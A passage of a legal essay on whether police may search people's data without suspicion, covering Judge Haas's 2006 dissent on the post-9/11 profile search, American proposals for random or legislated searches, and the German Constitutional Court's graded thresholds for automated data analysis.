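The duty gives parliament a reason to allow searches but rarely requires it to allow a particular one. Isensee also accepted that the police still need a statute before they interfere with anyone's rights. Critics reply with Denninger's worry that the preventive state's pursuit of safety has no natural stopping point.

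### Why a rule of suspicion may protect the careful

A second argument is that suspicion depends on somebody noticing signs of a crime. In most crimes the victim notices and calls the police. An attack in preparation has no victim yet, and competent planners give their neighbours nothing to report. If the police may look only at people they already suspect, they will tend to miss the careful planners.

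Detectives add that the police often hold the decisive facts without knowing it. In a statement to the interior ministry, the detectives' union BDK (2026) wrote that the main problem of modern police work is an inability to analyse information rather than a lack of it, because the data lie unstructured in separate systems. Its chairman had complained in BDK's *Keine Palantire für die Polizei?* (2023) that officers were fighting criminal and terrorist networks as they had twenty years earlier. The union stresses that the analysis would cover only data the police have lawfully collected, so it sees the software as a way to use what the state already has without taking more from people.

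Supporters also argue that an automated search can be less of a burden on most people than ordinary detective work. Suppose the police know only that someone has bought a worrying amount of a chemical, and a wholesaler's list contains 300 customers. Detectives could visit all 300 and question their employers and neighbours, but then 299 harmless people would have to explain themselves and perhaps live with the gossip. If the police instead ran the names through their files, they could visit only the four customers with a relevant record, and the other 296 would never hear of it.

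The comparison is persuasive if the police would otherwise have made the 300 visits. If nothing had happened to prompt any visits, the machine check adds a burden, however small, without replacing a harsher measure.

### Judge Haas's dissent

Judge Evelyn Haas combined these arguments in her dissent from the Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 4 April 2006*. The case went back to the weeks after 11 September 2001. Some of the attackers turned out to have lived in Germany, and police forces across the country began looking for "sleepers", terrorists who live inconspicuously until they strike. They used a profile search (*Rasterfahndung*), in which the police obtain data from other bodies and compare them with a list of features.

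In North Rhine-Westphalia a local court ordered registration offices, universities and the Central Register of Foreigners to hand over data on men born between October 1960 and October 1983. The police received about 5.2 million records and filtered them for Muslim students and former students aged 18 to 40 who came from listed countries, which left 11,004 matches. A Moroccan student in Duisburg complained, and Germany's Constitutional Court ruled in his favour by six votes to two, because the constitution allows such a search only where there is a concrete danger. Judge Haas, who dissented, thought that both the statute and the Higher Regional Court's application of it were constitutional.

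She first argued that a search does not affect a person's basic right if the computer deletes their data at once, so this search had not affected the rights of the vast majority of the 5.2 million. This fits the facts only loosely, because the police may have held some of the data that produced no match for weeks. The court order dates from 2 October 2001, and the state's data protection officer reported that this data was gone by 10 December.

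Haas considered the interference minor for everyone else, because the police had used only data that people had already given to public bodies or that those bodies kept for them. She argued that anyone could discover a person's sex, address or field of study by watching them or asking around. She said the same of religion, since most Muslims in Germany practise openly, and she did not think a secret search could stigmatise them. In her view, citizens would understand that police looking for religious extremists must consider religion, just as police looking for a female offender must consider sex.

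The comparison between selecting men by religion in 2001 and looking for a woman is weak, because police who look for a woman usually have a witness who saw one. In 2001 the police did not know whether there was anybody to find, and they chose religion because they thought it made a man more likely to be a terrorist.

Haas also refused to add up burdens across people. In her view, the student was no worse off for the police having checked millions of others. She thought the size of the search even protected him, since nobody can take in millions of records, and individuals remain anonymous in practice until the list shrinks to fewer than a hundred names and officers start looking into each one.

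The majority had objected that the search might intimidate people and that those affected did not know of it. Haas called these objections contradictory. But a person can know that the police run such searches without knowing whether her own name came up, and the census judgment had identified that uncertainty as the harm. Haas had a stronger argument when she asked what people could do differently. Nobody changes sex or a past choice of degree because of a check that takes seconds, whereas fear of bombs does keep people away from trains, restaurants and crowds.

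Haas's dissent centred on a claim close to Isensee's, that people formed states for protection and gave up self-help, so when the state protects them it strengthens their freedom. On this view everyone gains, including the student, who can ride the underground with less fear and must accept a slight burden in return. This assumes that the search made him safer, but by 2006 it had not led the police to any sleepers.

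Haas's most practical argument was about time. The statute required a present danger, meaning that the harm has begun or will almost certainly occur very soon, but the search took 20 months. She concluded that the police could never finish such a search during a present danger, and probably not during a concrete danger either, so requiring either one would allow the method only when it was useless. She relied instead on the established rule that the greater the feared harm, the less probable it has to be. She read the rule as also giving the police more time, because it is harder to predict when a less probable event will happen.

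For similar reasons she rejected the majority's demand for a link between the danger and the people searched. The police use a profile search when they do not know who the offenders are, to find out who has such a link.

She also thought the facts of 2001 were sufficient. Two of the September 11 attackers had lived in North Rhine-Westphalia, and the police knew of 42 people there they regarded as contacts or supporters of Osama bin Laden's network. Afghanistan's ambassador had threatened retaliation against countries that joined the American strikes. The Bundesverfassungsgericht (Federal Constitutional Court) answers in the full German text that none of this pointed to anyone preparing an attack in Germany.

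Finally, Haas accused her colleagues of taking a decision that belonged to parliament. She argued that a legislature should be free to allow slight interferences to find out whether a danger exists, and that a later majority could repeal the law if it went too far. Officers already search airline passengers and visitors to large events without suspicion, and in her view most people find that more of a nuisance than a comparison of stored data. She said the court had left the state "largely defenceless" by making a concrete danger a constitutional requirement. The court has since accepted the lower threshold of an identifiable danger for covert surveillance, which meets part of her complaint. The lower threshold doesn't help the police find sleepers, because they must already know whom they want to watch.

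Even Haas required a well-founded occasion for such early inquiries. She no longer required a link to a particular person, but something still had to prompt the search.

### What the police ask for

The police organisations that support automated analysis today also ask for less than their critics often assume. On 21 September 2026 the Bundestag's interior committee heard experts on three government bills that would permit automated data analysis and face searches on the internet. The Bundestag's *Geteiltes Echo zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse* (2026) reports that their views ranged from approval to complete rejection. *Sachverständige halten Gesetzentwürfe für verfassungswidrig* (Köver, 2026) reports that nearly all of the eight experts wanted changes, except those representing the police.

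Martina Link, vice-president of the Federal Criminal Police Office, called the powers timely and praised the bills for not tying the police to a particular technology. She saw an advantage in using outside face-search companies such as PimEyes, because the police would not have to collect and store public images themselves, which the European Union's AI Act forbids. Köver objects that the companies break the same act when they build their collections, so the police would be relying on others to do what the law forbids them to do.

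Alexander Poitz, deputy chairman of the police union GdP, told the committee that the draft separated publicly accessible data from protected private communication, and that authorities could retrieve sensitive data only when they had cause and met certain conditions. In its spring statement on the draft for criminal procedure, the GdP (2026) had welcomed automated analysis of lawfully stored data and expressly approved the draft's ban on open searches without cause. It warned that vague thresholds leave officers with legal uncertainty, more paperwork and evidence that courts may throw out.

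A rival union, the DPolG, said the police had urgently needed such tools for some time, but complained that legislators scatter new definitions of danger, often without explanation, across statutes that officers have to use every day. The GdP's Thuringian branch went further, calling the state's planned police law excessive and demanding clear limits on surveillance with artificial intelligence (Schwarzbeck 2026, *Polizeigewerkschaft kritisiert Polizeigesetz*).

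By "occasion", these unions mean a reason to open a search. They accept a threshold for the search as a whole but not for each person in the pool, so they disagree with lawyers who want a link between the person and the danger.

The detectives' best example also involves a suspect. The BDK cites the arrest of Daniela Klette, a former member of the Red Army Faction terrorist group who had been wanted for decades, and writes that commercial face-search tools produced important leads. Her case supports searching everybody's pictures for a known person, which is easier to defend than searching everybody's records to find out whom to suspect.

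### Everyone, or a random few

*Randomization and the Fourth Amendment* (2011), by the US law professors Bernard Harcourt and Tracey Meares, goes further than Haas and argues that a search without suspicion can be fairer than one with it. The Fourth Amendment to the US constitution bans unreasonable searches. Harcourt and Meares consider the term "individualised" suspicion misleading. An officer who stops a young man with a bulging pocket on a street known for drug dealing usually knows nothing about this particular man. He applies a generalisation about young men, pockets and streets that he picks himself, in seconds.

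New York's street stops support the case for searching without suspicion, because requiring a reason did not keep police from choosing whom to stop much as they liked. Between January 2004 and June 2012 the city's police made 4.4 million stops, each of which legally required reasonable suspicion. A federal judge who reviewed the stops in 2013 noted that 88 per cent had led to neither an arrest nor a summons. More than 80 per cent of the people stopped were Black or Hispanic, though these groups made up about half the city's population. Officers often justified a stop by ticking a box for "furtive movements".

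Guards who search every traveller at a station, or every twentieth one, don't choose whom to search. Harcourt and Meares still want evidence to justify the search. In their view, if one traveller in 500 carries an illegal weapon, the level of suspicion for a programme of random searches is one in 500. Courts should ask whether that is high enough and whether the police treat people even-handedly. A random search in a place where almost nobody carries weapons would fail the first test.

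Christopher Slobogin and Barry Friedman, also law professors, look to legislation for the missing protection. Slobogin calls surveillance "panvasive" when it reaches large numbers of people whom nobody suspects. In *Panvasive Surveillance, Political Process Theory, and the Nondelegation Doctrine* (2014), he proposes that a legislature must authorise such a programme and state its purpose. The police would then have to write rules that the public can see and comment on, and apply them evenly to everyone in the affected group. A court would check whether this process took place and whether the people who bear the burden had a voice in it. For searches aimed at a particular person, he still requires suspicion, and more of it for more intrusive searches.

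In *Unwarranted* (2017), Friedman distinguishes investigations of suspects from programmes such as airport screening. Investigators need cause and usually a warrant. Screeners cannot have cause to search each person, so the safeguard has to be a requirement to search everyone or choose people at random, under rules that elected representatives have approved in advance.

Both proposals rest on an idea that Justice Robert Jackson expressed in a 1949 US Supreme Court opinion, that officials who must impose a burden on everybody will keep it tolerable because otherwise the majority will vote them out. A German lawyer would find half of this familiar, since every interference with rights in Germany already needs a statute. The new element is the claim that an equally shared burden can take the place of a reason to search a particular person.

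### What would replace suspicion

Supporters of searching before there is a suspect usually propose several other limits to replace the requirement of suspicion. The evidence on how well these limits work comes mostly from failures that became public, which show how a safeguard can fail but not how often it works.

Judicial approval means that a judge checks the offence, data sources, search criteria and deletion date in the application before the search starts. This safeguard failed in the profile search of 2001. The local court in Düsseldorf allowed the search, the regional court and the Higher Regional Court upheld it, and in 2006 the Constitutional Court found that all three had violated the student's rights. The statute required a present danger, but the regional court had been satisfied that serious harm could not be ruled out, and the Higher Regional Court had accepted a remote possibility.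 In the same nationwide operation, courts in Frankfurt and Wiesbaden found no present danger, while others in Koblenz and Mainz did.

The case also counts against suspicion rules, because the judges had a strict threshold and weakened it under the influence of the attacks. For *Wer kontrolliert die Telefonüberwachung?* (2003), Otto Backes and Christoph Gusy studied German telephone-tapping files from calmer times and found that judges almost never refused an application and mostly adopted the wording submitted to them. The BDK points out that face searches tend to be urgent, so the police will often order them before asking a judge.

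**Logging** means recording who searched for what, when and why, so that supervisors can trace misuse and officers know they can. In August 2018 someone at a Frankfurt police station looked up a lawyer who had represented the family of a man murdered by the National Socialist Underground. Soon afterwards she received a threat against her small daughter that included their home address. The log led investigators to the station and to an officer's account. They would have learned less from a paper file. But colleagues could use the same account, and the investigators could not prove who had typed the query.

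In an **audit**, an outside body such as a data protection authority draws samples from the logs and compares them with the rules. In 2013 the Federal Constitutional Court required such audits for the national counter-terrorism database at least about every two years. Auditors can check only what the system records, so the gap in Hesse's logging rules also limits its audits.

Rules can also fail unnoticed for years. From 2006 the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, collected the phone records of most Americans under orders from a secret court. Its analysts were supposed to search the records only for numbers about which they had reasonable suspicion. In early 2009 the government's own lawyers told the court that the agency had been comparing new records every day with a list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 met that standard. The judge wrote that this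 central safeguard "has never functioned effectively".

**Deletion** limits the harm of a search by removing the records that did not match. It worked in 2001, though slowly. The police erased 5,222,717 records, and the data carriers were destroyed. Deletion works badly in systems that were not designed for it. The English High Court ruled in 2012 that London's police could not simply keep custody photographs of people who were never convicted. Five years later, a government review still left it to those people to apply for deletion, because removing the pictures would have taken so much manual work. At the September hearing, Pia Sombetzki of AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on automated decisions, said she expects the deletion duties in the federal bills to have no effect, since a face search needs a standing database of faces.

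Published rules let outsiders see what the police may do and object before the police act. New York's city council passed a law in 2020 that requires the police to publish a policy for each surveillance technology. Two years later, the city's inspector general for the police found that the department had grouped different tools together and described them in such general terms that the policies were of limited use for oversight. Publication alone did not produce the informed public debate that Slobogin and Friedman have in mind.

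Markus Löffelmann, a professor at the federal university for public administration, told the Bundestag committee that the safeguards and thresholds in the bill on face searches were insufficient. He said automated data analysis was perhaps the most powerful instrument the legislature had had to decide on in 25 years, and that the groundwork for regulating it was still missing.

### Witnesses, silence and uneven files

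It is widely agreed that the police may keep lawfully collected data, but much of it concerns witnesses and victims. The Humanistische Union's *Gemeinsame Stellungnahme zu den Gesetzentwürfen zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse in der Polizeiarbeit* warns that reporting a crime, or attending a demonstration where the police check identities, can contribute to a later hit in an automated search. If witnesses began to fear this, the police would lose reports that most suspicion depends on.

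A legislator can answer this objection by keeping witnesses and victims out of the analysis, but a link search may then miss a useful connection that runs through a witness, such as a landlord who once reported a break-in at a flat that the plotters now use. Supporters who want the full benefit of the pool therefore can't rely only on the data being lawful. They have to argue that the witness should bear the burden for the sake of others, as Haas did with the student.

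The second objection concerns Jackson's idea that a shared burden keeps itself in check. Airport screening is a good example. In 2010 American travellers protested against body scanners that showed them almost naked. Congress then required machines that display only a generic outline, and by 2013 the authorities had withdrawn the scanners that could not do so. People do not notice a database search, however. Haas counted this in the search's favour, but it also means that voters have no reason to complain.

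Friedman and Slobogin could answer that organised groups can object on behalf of the people searched, as they do in Germany. In its *Stellungnahme der Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte e.V* (2026), the civil-rights organisation GFF called the draft for criminal procedure largely unconstitutional and asked the justice ministry to drop the new powers. Parliament could also require the police to publish how many people each search covered and to notify those whose records produced a false hit. These measures would help, although a yearly statistic is unlikely to move voters as the scanners did.

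The third objection is that applying the same rule to everyone treats people equally only if the data were collected evenly. Suppose two districts each have 10,000 residents and the same rate of offending, but officers patrol one three times as heavily and record 900 residents there against 300 in the other. Software that searches all the files will apply the same criteria to everyone on file, with no discretion of its own. It will still produce roughly three times as many hits in the first district, because the officers who filled the database had a lot of discretion.

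Searching registers that cover the whole population treats people equally only at the first step. The search of 2001 started from such registers, which included every man of the right age, but the police then filtered them by religion and origin. To be equal at both steps, a search would have to examine everybody and use no criteria that single out a group, which would make it either very intrusive or nearly useless for finding sleepers.

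The American argument supports automated analysis less than it first seems to. In *Against Prediction* (2007), Harcourt had argued against choosing whom to police by statistical profile, partly because the police find more crime wherever they look harder and then take the result as confirmation. Random selection appealed to him because it leaves no room for a profile, but pattern searches and risk scores are ways of applying one.

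## How the German Constitutional Court scales the reason to the intrusion

Germany's police unions accept that officers need a reason for each search. Many constitutional lawyers also want a reason for each person whose records police software searches. The Federal Constitutional Court takes a position between the two: it permits some suspicionless measures but requires a stronger reason the more heavily a measure interferes with people's rights.

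The Court judges a reason by what the police want to protect, which might be a life or a bicycle, and by how firmly the facts point to harm, which can range from a general worry about stations to a man with a rucksack on his way to one. If a statute requires too weak a reason for the interference it allows, parliament can require a stronger one or reduce the interference, for example by giving the software less data to search.

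The court worked this out over nearly two decades, in cases that began with the hunt for sleepers after 11 September 2001.

### Looking for people who behave normally

The student from Duisburg whose complaint Judge Haas wanted to reject was one of 11,004 men whom the police of North Rhine-Westphalia had selected from 5.2 million records. Police forces across Germany sent 31,988 such records to the Federal Criminal Police Office, which stored them in a database of possible sleepers. It compared them with other lists, including lists of people who held pilot's licences or needed security clearance for nuclear work. By the time of the Federal Constitutional Court's *Headnotes to the Order of the First Senate of 4 April 2006* (2006), the police had found no sleepers this way, and no prosecutor had charged any of the men on evidence from the search.

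The poor result did not decide the case, because a police power counts as suitable if it helps towards its aim at all. The judges also saw no milder method that would have worked as well, so the case depended on whether the burden was excessive.

The court considered the burden considerable. The statute let the police demand almost any data from almost any public or private body. The police had combined nationality and field of study with religion, which many people want to keep private, and with enough such data they could come close to a complete picture of a person. The men who matched had done nothing to prompt the search, yet they ran a higher risk of further investigation, and the publicity could stigmatise Muslims in general. The court was sure that the search interfered with the rights of the men who matched. But in weighing the interference, it took account of all 5.2 million people,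 because it sees informational self-determination as a condition of democracy as well as a personal right.

Sleepers posed a further problem because they live as inconspicuously as they can. In earlier profile searches, the police had looked for unusual behaviour. In the late 1970s, for example, they searched for Red Army Faction hideouts by looking for electricity customers who paid in cash. In 2001, ordinary behaviour became part of the profile instead, so the police could have no specific grounds for picking out any of the men.

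The Düsseldorf courts had approved the search under the rule that the required probability of harm falls as the threatened harm grows. Since the harm could hardly be greater, they had accepted little more than the possibility of an attack. The Federal Constitutional Court kept the rule but held that the required probability also rises with the severity of the interference. It also required some probability, based on specific facts, however great the threatened harm.

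The court held that a general threat could not justify a profile search. The persistent danger of terrorism after the attacks, or tension in foreign policy, does not show that anyone is preparing an attack in Germany. Most police measures target people with some connection to the danger, but a profile search lacks this connection by design. The court concluded that the reason for the search as a whole had to make up for this, and it required at least a concrete danger. It also argued that the statute let the police request other data that they needed "in the individual case", and that nobody can tell what they need without a specific case. If the case is terrorism in general, every file in the country could be useful.

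The court did make one concession to the police. North Rhine-Westphalia's law allowed a search only when there was a present danger. The judges considered this stricter than the constitution requires, because a search that takes months would usually come too late to avert such a danger. A concrete danger is enough, and it can last for a long time. If specific facts showed that sleepers were living in Germany and might strike at any moment, the police could search for them.

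The judges also answered the argument from a right to security, agreeing that the state has a duty to protect people's lives but holding that it must do so by constitutional means. If the duty could justify any measure that was useful and had no milder alternative, the last step of the proportionality test would no longer protect anyone.

### Everyone's phone records

Four years later the court judged a measure that affected far more people. A 2006 European directive required member states to make phone and internet companies keep traffic data, the records of who contacted whom, when and from where. Germany set the period at six months and included emails and internet access, but not the content of messages or the websites people visited.

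In its *Headnotes to the Judgment of the First Senate of 2 March 2010* (2010), the Federal Constitutional Court called the recording of nearly everyone's everyday contacts a particularly serious interference, on a scale the German legal system had never seen. Such records can reveal a good deal about what people talked about. If a woman calls a cancer specialist, then her sister, then a hospice, the phone company can infer that the calls were probably about a serious illness. The court also feared that people would have a vague, alarming feeling of being watched, though, as in the census case, it offered no measurements.

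Despite its 2006 decision, the court held that storing data for six months without a specific event to prompt it could be lawful. The court had always forbidden the state to stockpile personal data for undecided purposes, but here the purposes could be fixed in advance. The companies also held the data in many separate stores to which the state had no direct access, and would delete it after six months, a period the court regarded as barely tolerable.

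The state may have everybody's records stored without suspicion, but it needs a strong reason to obtain anyone's. Prosecutors need specific facts that suggest a serious offence, and the offence must be serious in the particular case, not just listed as serious. The police need facts that indicate a concrete danger to life, limb, freedom, the state or the general public. They may also act somewhat earlier, on conditions that the court later used to define an identifiable danger. The same rules apply to the intelligence services, and the judges acknowledged that this would often deny them access, since their job is to look for threats long before there is a danger.

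The German law met neither these conditions nor the court's demands on data security. The court declared it void, and the companies had to delete the data they had stored. But Germany could have passed a new version that met the court's requirements. Kaiser (2010) wrote in a case note, *German data retention provisions unconstitutional in their present form*, that the court left the directive untouched and "met the data protectionists halfway".

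The court accepted this store of data only as an exception. Legislators may not collect everything that could one day help the police, because the German constitution forbids the state to record everything citizens do with their freedom. While the phone records exist, legislators have "considerably less leeway" to collect other data without a specific occasion. Whether a new measure is lawful therefore depends partly on which others are already in force. Alexander Roßnagel, a law professor who had answered the court's technical and legal questions in the case, called this an *Überwachungs-Gesamtrechnung*, an overall account of surveillance, and lawyers have discussed the idea since the judgment.

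The idea is attractive because people live under all the measures at once. A court that examines each law alone could approve twenty of them without noticing their combined effect. But it is hard to see how anyone would calculate the total, because phone records, number-plate cameras and police databases have no common unit. If the total were too high, someone would also have to decide whether to remove the newest law or the least useful one. The court did not base any of its later judgments described here on the total.

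The idea works better when applied to a single person, as the Federal Constitutional Court did in its *Headnotes to the Judgment of the First Senate of 20 April 2016*. Several measures that are each lawful, such as a tracker, a tapped phone and an observation team, violate human dignity if together they record nearly every movement and remark over a long period. Authorities that watch the same person must therefore coordinate. An officer can comply with this rule by asking her colleagues what measures they are already using.

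### Acting before a concrete danger

The 2016 judgment concerned powers that the Federal Criminal Police Office received in 2009 to prevent international terrorism. The office could tap phones, bug homes, secretly search computers, use informants and fit trackers to cars. Lawyers, journalists, a doctor, a psychologist and several current and former members of parliament challenged these powers. The court accepted them in principle but found fault with many of the details.

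The court also decided how early the police may act. It held that the constitution does not permanently bind parliament to the concrete danger required by traditional police law. Terrorists often plan far ahead, act alone and have no criminal record, so a law may let the police start sooner, when there is an identifiable danger. An officer's intuition that surveillance might turn something up is not enough. In terrorism cases, a danger can be identifiable even when the police don't yet know what kind of attack to expect. The court gave the example of a person who enters Germany after attending a terrorist training camp.

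Within this framework, the reason the police need still depends on the measure. They may bug a home only if there is an acute danger, meaning that serious harm is highly probable. They may use a bug or a secret computer search only against a person responsible for the danger. One of his contacts may also have his phone tapped or be observed, but only if he has a specific link to the danger. An independent body, usually a judge, must normally approve covert measures beforehand. Some conversations, such as a confession to a priest or an intimate talk with a spouse, belong to a core of private life that the police may not target for any reason.

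The same judgment sets the rule for reusing data. Suppose the police lawfully tap Brandt's phone and hear him say that a friend has been collecting petrol cans to burn down a hostel for asylum seekers, and that a cousin does building work without paying tax. The court asks whether the new purpose is important enough that the constitution would allow a new phone tap for it. Protecting the people in the hostel is important enough, but catching the cousin is not. The police may therefore follow up the remark about the petrol cans, even though they don't yet have enough facts for a new tap. The remark must be a specific lead, but the police need not show an identifiable danger again, because that threshold applies to listening to Brandt, not to using what they heard.

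The court declared only two provisions void. It let most of the others stay in force, with conditions, until the end of June 2018 so that parliament could rewrite them.

### The rewritten law

Parliament passed a new act in 2017, expressly to implement the judgment, and it took effect in May 2018. Complainants including lawyers, a political activist and football fans challenged it before the Federal Constitutional Court, which found parts of it unconstitutional in its *Judgment of 1 October 2024* (2024).

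One mistake was that the act let the office covertly observe a suspect's contacts under a lower threshold than it set for observing the suspect. If Brandt had merely seemed to intend an offence, officers might have been allowed to follow his flatmate but not him. Before the office observes a contact, the court now requires at least that comparable surveillance of the person responsible for the danger would be lawful.

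The other mistake concerned the shared network of the federal and Länder police. The act let the office store there the name, birth date, address and alleged offence of anyone who had been charged with a crime. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Certain powers of the Federal Criminal Police Office for data collection* (2024), a charge alone does not justify this storage, since it is uncertain whether the person committed even that offence. The police need facts from which they can predict that the person will probably be involved in future offences, and that these particular data will help to prevent or solve them. The law must also set a time limit, because such a prediction weakens if nothing new happens. The office replied that it did make predictions in practice, but the court considered only what the law allowed.

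The judges also held that police must normally delete data from covert surveillance once the case is closed, unless the data have produced a specific lead in the meantime. They found that the act met this requirement. For the two flawed provisions, they again set conditions and a deadline, this time 31 July 2025. These rules also affect automated analysis, because software can only search data the police have kept.

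### What Hesse and Hamburg allowed

In February 2023 the court reviewed two Land statutes on automated data analysis by the police. Hesse had passed the first such statute in 2018, a year after it bought Palantir's platform. Hamburg copied most of the text in 2019 but had never used the power by the time of the ruling. Both statutes let the police analyse stored data in "justified individual cases", either to avert a danger to certain important interests or to prevent offences for which investigators may tap phones. The court examined only the second purpose, which accounted for most of the searches in Hesse, because it found the rest of the complaints inadmissible.

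The statutes put almost no limit on the data or the method. The Hesse statute referred to stored data of any kind. The Hamburg statute mentioned police filing systems, but the police can create a new one whenever they like and fill it with data from elsewhere. The software could look for relationships between people, groups and objects and evaluate everything statistically. Hamburg's legislature had replaced the word "analysis" with "interpretation" to rule out self-learning programs, but the judges found no significant difference between the two words.

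Both governments stressed that the police did much less than the law permitted. The Federal Constitutional Court declined to take this into account, and did the same a year later with the Federal Criminal Police Office. It did accept their argument for the software, that investigators face ever larger streams of data in ever more formats and that an ordinary search may miss signs of a serious crime or find them too late. It found that the aim was legitimate and that no milder means would have worked as well, so the outcome again depended on whether the burden was excessive.

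The states could also have argued that the police already held the data lawfully, so analysing it did nothing new to anyone. The judges agreed that detectives normally connect one fact with another. But purpose limitation, the rule that governs such reuse, dates from a time when people did this by hand, which limited how much they could link. Police forces buy analysis software to remove that limit, so they can no longer rely on it to protect the people in their files.

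The software can also produce information that was in none of the files. Suppose a noise complaint records a man as a guest in a flat across town, an accident report puts his car in the same street at seven one morning, and a seized phone links his number to the woman who lives there. Together the records suggest an affair, which none of them would suggest alone. The court therefore requires one justification for using each record again, under the 2016 rule, and another for what the analysis newly reveals. It holds that an analysis interferes with the rights of everyone whose data the software uses, including people whose records turn up nothing. The court considers the interference less serious for them because the check takes seconds and has no consequences.

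### What makes an analysis heavier or lighter

The weight of this second interference varies so much that the court refused to set a single threshold for it. It went through the features that affect that weight and treated each as something a legislature can adjust.

The severity of the intrusion depends mostly on the type and amount of data. An analysis becomes more intrusive as its sources spread from one police force to other Länder, other authorities, intelligence services, foreign states, social networks or the open internet. It is less intrusive if the law excludes biometric data and data from intrusive surveillance, if old records drop out after a fixed period, or if officers have to add files by hand for each case. Limiting access to a small group of users with narrowly defined tasks also reduces the intrusion, since they will run fewer searches. The court attaches particular importance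 to whose data are used. A pool limited to people whom the police suspect of serious offences, and their close contacts, exposes few bystanders to a mistaken investigation, while case files and radio cell data bring in thousands.

How serious the intrusion is also depends on what the software does with the data. Comparing a name with a list is a minor intrusion. It becomes more serious with each further step the program takes without human intervention. It also becomes more serious if the program's complexity makes it hard to check how it got its result, because people then can't trace and correct its errors.

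The openness of a search depends on what the officer knows before starting. A search for a particular phone number rests on the facts of a case. A search for unnamed people with certain features is a heavier interference, because the link between the person and the danger arises only during the processing. The heaviest kind looks for statistical oddities without any search term from a case. The court forbids the police to sift large amounts of personal data for unknown patterns unless specific grounds in the individual case or legal limits on the method confine the search. A law that permits the police to look for statistical correlations must also ensure that the data are good enough and do not lead to distorted or discriminatory results.

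The seriousness of the intrusion also depends on the kind of result the analysis produces. An analysis that only marks places is generally less serious. The court regards a score for how dangerous someone is as particularly serious, because it goes beyond reporting matches and adds an automated judgement.

Self-learning systems can be among the most intrusive, because they can refine a profile that an officer wrote or create their own. If the software comes from a private company or a foreign state, outsiders might also manipulate it or access the data unnoticed. The court allows police to use such systems only with special procedural safeguards.

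### The reason that each level requires

| How heavy the analysis is | What it must protect | How firm the facts must be |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy, because the data or the methods are broad | Particularly weighty interests, such as life, limb, freedom, the security of the state or vital infrastructure | At least an identifiable danger |
| Lighter, because the law narrows both | Interests of considerable weight, for example by preventing considerable offences | At least an identifiable danger |
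| Lighter, because the law narrows both | Particularly weighty interests | Specific grounds that may fall short of an identifiable danger |
| No more revealing than slow work by hand, or concerned only with places | Whatever purpose limitation allows | Whatever purpose limitation requires |

A highly intrusive analysis needs both a very important interest to protect and an identifiable danger, while a less intrusive one needs only one of the two. The police may never run a preventive analysis of personal data without any grounds.

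If a legislature wants to let the police search before there is an identifiable danger, the law itself must state which collections of data the software may use and how much the software may do on its own. The law must also expressly exclude self-learning systems and data from bugged homes or secret computer searches. Officials may settle technical details but must publish them. The judges explained that ordinary police powers become clearer over time because people sue and courts interpret the law, whereas hardly anybody learns that software has analysed their data.

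The court left open whether a law that does require an identifiable danger must also limit the data and the methods. If it need not, the police could use everything they have once they knew enough about Brandt to meet that requirement.

### One query, two pools

Suppose the informant had been vaguer, and said only that somebody in a bar told him "someone" wanted to do something with explosives at the station one day. An attack is not probable enough to count as a concrete danger. There is no identifiable danger either, because the facts don't point to a particular person or a foreseeable time. An officer wants the software to list everybody whose entries mention explosives and who has driven a hired van.

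In one version, she can search a pool of 3,000 people whom the state's own police suspect of offences with weapons or explosives. The pool contains details from ordinary investigations and nothing from tapped phones. The software only compares the two features, and it returns five names, all of people the police already had some reason to look at. By the court's criteria this is a fairly light intrusion, and since lives are at stake, the talk in the bar could be enough to justify it, provided that a statute sets all these limits.

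In the other version, she types the same query into a platform that holds every case file in the state, along with phone data. She gets ninety names. One is a chemistry teacher who reported that someone had broken into her school's storeroom and taken substances that can be used in explosives. A year later, another driver hit her hired van. Officers may now ring the headmaster to ask about her. The query is the same, but the interference is now heavy, and the talk in the bar can no longer justify it. The police would need something like the facts they had in the original case, where the informant named Brandt and the guard remembered him.

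If the officer only wants to look up Brandt in a single file that any detective could read, purpose limitation is enough. The method can also matter more than the size of the pool. If a learning program scored each of the 3,000 suspects for dangerousness, she would again need an identifiable danger.

The example shows a drawback of the rule. A bomber with no record isn't in the small pool, and the police may not search the large one until they have a fair idea of whom they are looking for, although they would want to search it sooner. If the facts make an attack probable enough for a concrete danger, they may search it without knowing who the attacker is, but a vague rumour isn't enough. This is a milder form of Judge Haas's complaint, and the court accepts the drawback.

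### What became of the two laws

Both laws fell far short of these standards. They allowed the most intrusive kind of analysis, and the words "justified individual case" hardly limited when the police could use it. A Hessian minister had once explained that a case could be any procedure or project linked to an investigation. In practice, the Hessian police followed a stricter rule, which looked for a past offence and the prospect of similar ones, but this rule was not in the statute, and meeting it did not establish an identifiable danger. Another problem was that the list of offences includes acts of preparation, which are punishable before anyone is at risk, so the police could have run an analysis to prevent a step that was still far from doing harm.

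The court contrasted this with the national counter-terrorism database, which covers suspects and their close contacts. It had approved a power to analyse that database on the understanding that the authorities must already know roughly what kind of attack is threatened, or have identified a person whose own conduct creates a specific probability of an attack.

The court voided Hamburg's provision at once because the police had no plans to use it. The court let Hesse's continue until the end of September 2023 because the police relied on it and had not used the more far-reaching powers it gave them. Until then, the police could use it only if specific facts supported a suspicion that somebody had committed one of the particularly serious offences for which investigators may secretly search a computer, a shorter list than the one for phone taps. The circumstances of the case also had to suggest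 that similar offences would follow and endanger people's lives or health or the security of the state. Each time, officers had to explain in writing why the case met these conditions and why the data they used were suitable. They could not use anything from bugged homes, searched computers, phone taps, traffic data, long observations, informants or undercover officers.

This is still not an identifiable danger. The judges took the working rule of the Hessian police, tightened it and excluded the most sensitive data. They said the conditions did not determine what a new law should look like, but called the police's rule a possible starting point for a narrower power.

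### Too lenient, or too complicated

Some critics think that under this approach the court can hardly ever reject an intrusive power. In *A Pantomime of Privacy*, the American law professor Russell Miller argues from the 2016 judgment that such powers usually survive proportionality review in Germany once parliament has added enough detailed safeguards. He thinks citizens get precise rules on storage and deletion instead of the right to be left alone that they might have expected.

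The record gives him considerable support. In 2006 the court upheld the police statute and rejected only the way other courts had interpreted it. In 2010 it struck down the phone data law but gave instructions for a better one. Most of the provisions it faulted in 2016 and 2024 stayed in force while parliament revised them. Legislators can treat such a judgment as a drafting manual and go exactly as far as it allows, or a little further, since a mistake has few consequences for them. The two provisions the court found unconstitutional in October 2024 had been in force for more than six years.

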